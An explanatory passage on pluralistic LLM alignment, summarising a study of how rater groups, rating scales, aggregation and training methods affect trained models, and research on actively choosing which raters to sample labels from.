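In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared the effect of choosing different raters with that of technical decisions. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. Men rated the responses as less toxic than women did, and conservative and Black participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal and White participants did, respectively.

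The researchers then trained seven language models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' responses. The table gives average differences in percentage points. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt.

| Decision | Toxicity | Emotional awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | −3.5 | |
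| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | | +4.9 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | | +4.6 |
| Five-point scale instead of two-point | −4.4 | |
| Every rating kept instead of a majority vote | −8.4 | |
| DPO instead of GRPO | −13.9 | +5.5 |

Changing the raters had about as much effect as changing the scale, and less than changing the training method or the treatment of disagreement. Part of the effect of keeping every rating may come from having more data, since each response had about three ratings and a majority vote reduces them to one. It is fairer to compare averaging the ratings with picking one at random, because both leave one rating per response. Averaging lowered toxicity by 8.3 points more than picking at random, so information from several raters helped even without extra training examples.

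Individuals can want different things even when the differences between groups are small. People within each group disagreed a great deal, and demographic attributes predict individual judgements poorly. Everyone also rated responses from a single model on one subject, which limited the disagreements that could appear.

The scores don't show which group each model served best, either. Black participants had rated the original responses as more emotionally aware, but GPT-4o-mini scored the model trained on their ratings lower on that quality. Ali and colleagues would have needed to show the trained models' responses to new people from each group to learn which ones those people preferred.

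### Choosing whom to ask next

If a developer knows which group a model has to serve, some raters will be more useful than others. In *Active Multi-Task Representation Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson (2022) work out how to divide a data budget among training tasks when there is one target task. They write the target's weights as the combination of the training tasks' weights that has the smallest sum of squared coefficients. They then give each task examples in proportion to its squared coefficient.

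Cleo's tastes, for instance, equal 1.1 times Ada's plus 0.9 times Ben's. The squares of these weights are 1.21 and 0.81, so about 60% of the labels should come from Ada and 40% from Ben. Dividing the labels this way reduces the data needed most when few raters are relevant. If the target matches one of 1,000 training tasks and the rest are uninformative, sampling them all equally takes about 1,000 times as much training data as sampling only the matching one.

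The developer doesn't know these coefficients in advance, so the method estimates them in rounds. It samples every task a little, estimates which are relevant, and samples those more in the next round. Every task keeps a minimum share in case an early estimate was wrong. For linear representations, Chen and colleagues prove that this never does worse than equal sampling. In *Improved Active Multi-Task Representation Learning via Lasso* (2023), Wang, Chen and colleagues proved that a rule that concentrates on fewer tasks needs even less data.

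In an experiment with distorted images of handwritten digits, the original method matched or beat equal sampling on 136 of 160 target tasks and was 1.1 points more accurate on average. With a small neural network, the gain was 0.7 points. These gains are much smaller than the theoretical maximum. Nobody appears to have tested the method on human raters, who can't supply unlimited labels the way an image dataset can.

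The method also needs some data from the target, 200 to 500 examples per task in this experiment. A developer who wants to serve the Amharic-speaking farmer would first need choices made by other Amharic speakers. Those choices could show which existing raters are worth asking again. If the existing raters don't cover the relevant directions, the developer has to recruit new people.

Concentrating labels on one target increases the expected error when we don't know what a new user will need. Suppose there are ten kinds of rater, each covering a separate direction, and the error in a direction is inversely proportional to its number of labels. With 1,000 labels, equal sampling gives each direction 100. A targeted plan might give one direction 910 and the others 10 each. Its error would be about a ninth as large in the chosen direction but ten times as large in every other direction. If the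 new user is equally likely to need any of the ten, the targeted plan has about nine times the average error of equal sampling.

Random sampling from the future users' population is safer in that case, and bounds like Barreto and colleagues' require it. But it covers rare tastes only as often as they occur. A developer could begin with a random sample and then recruit more people like those whose choices the model predicts worst. Repeating questions would help here too, by identifying people who are hard to predict because their answers keep changing. Recruiting more people like them would add noise instead of a new direction.
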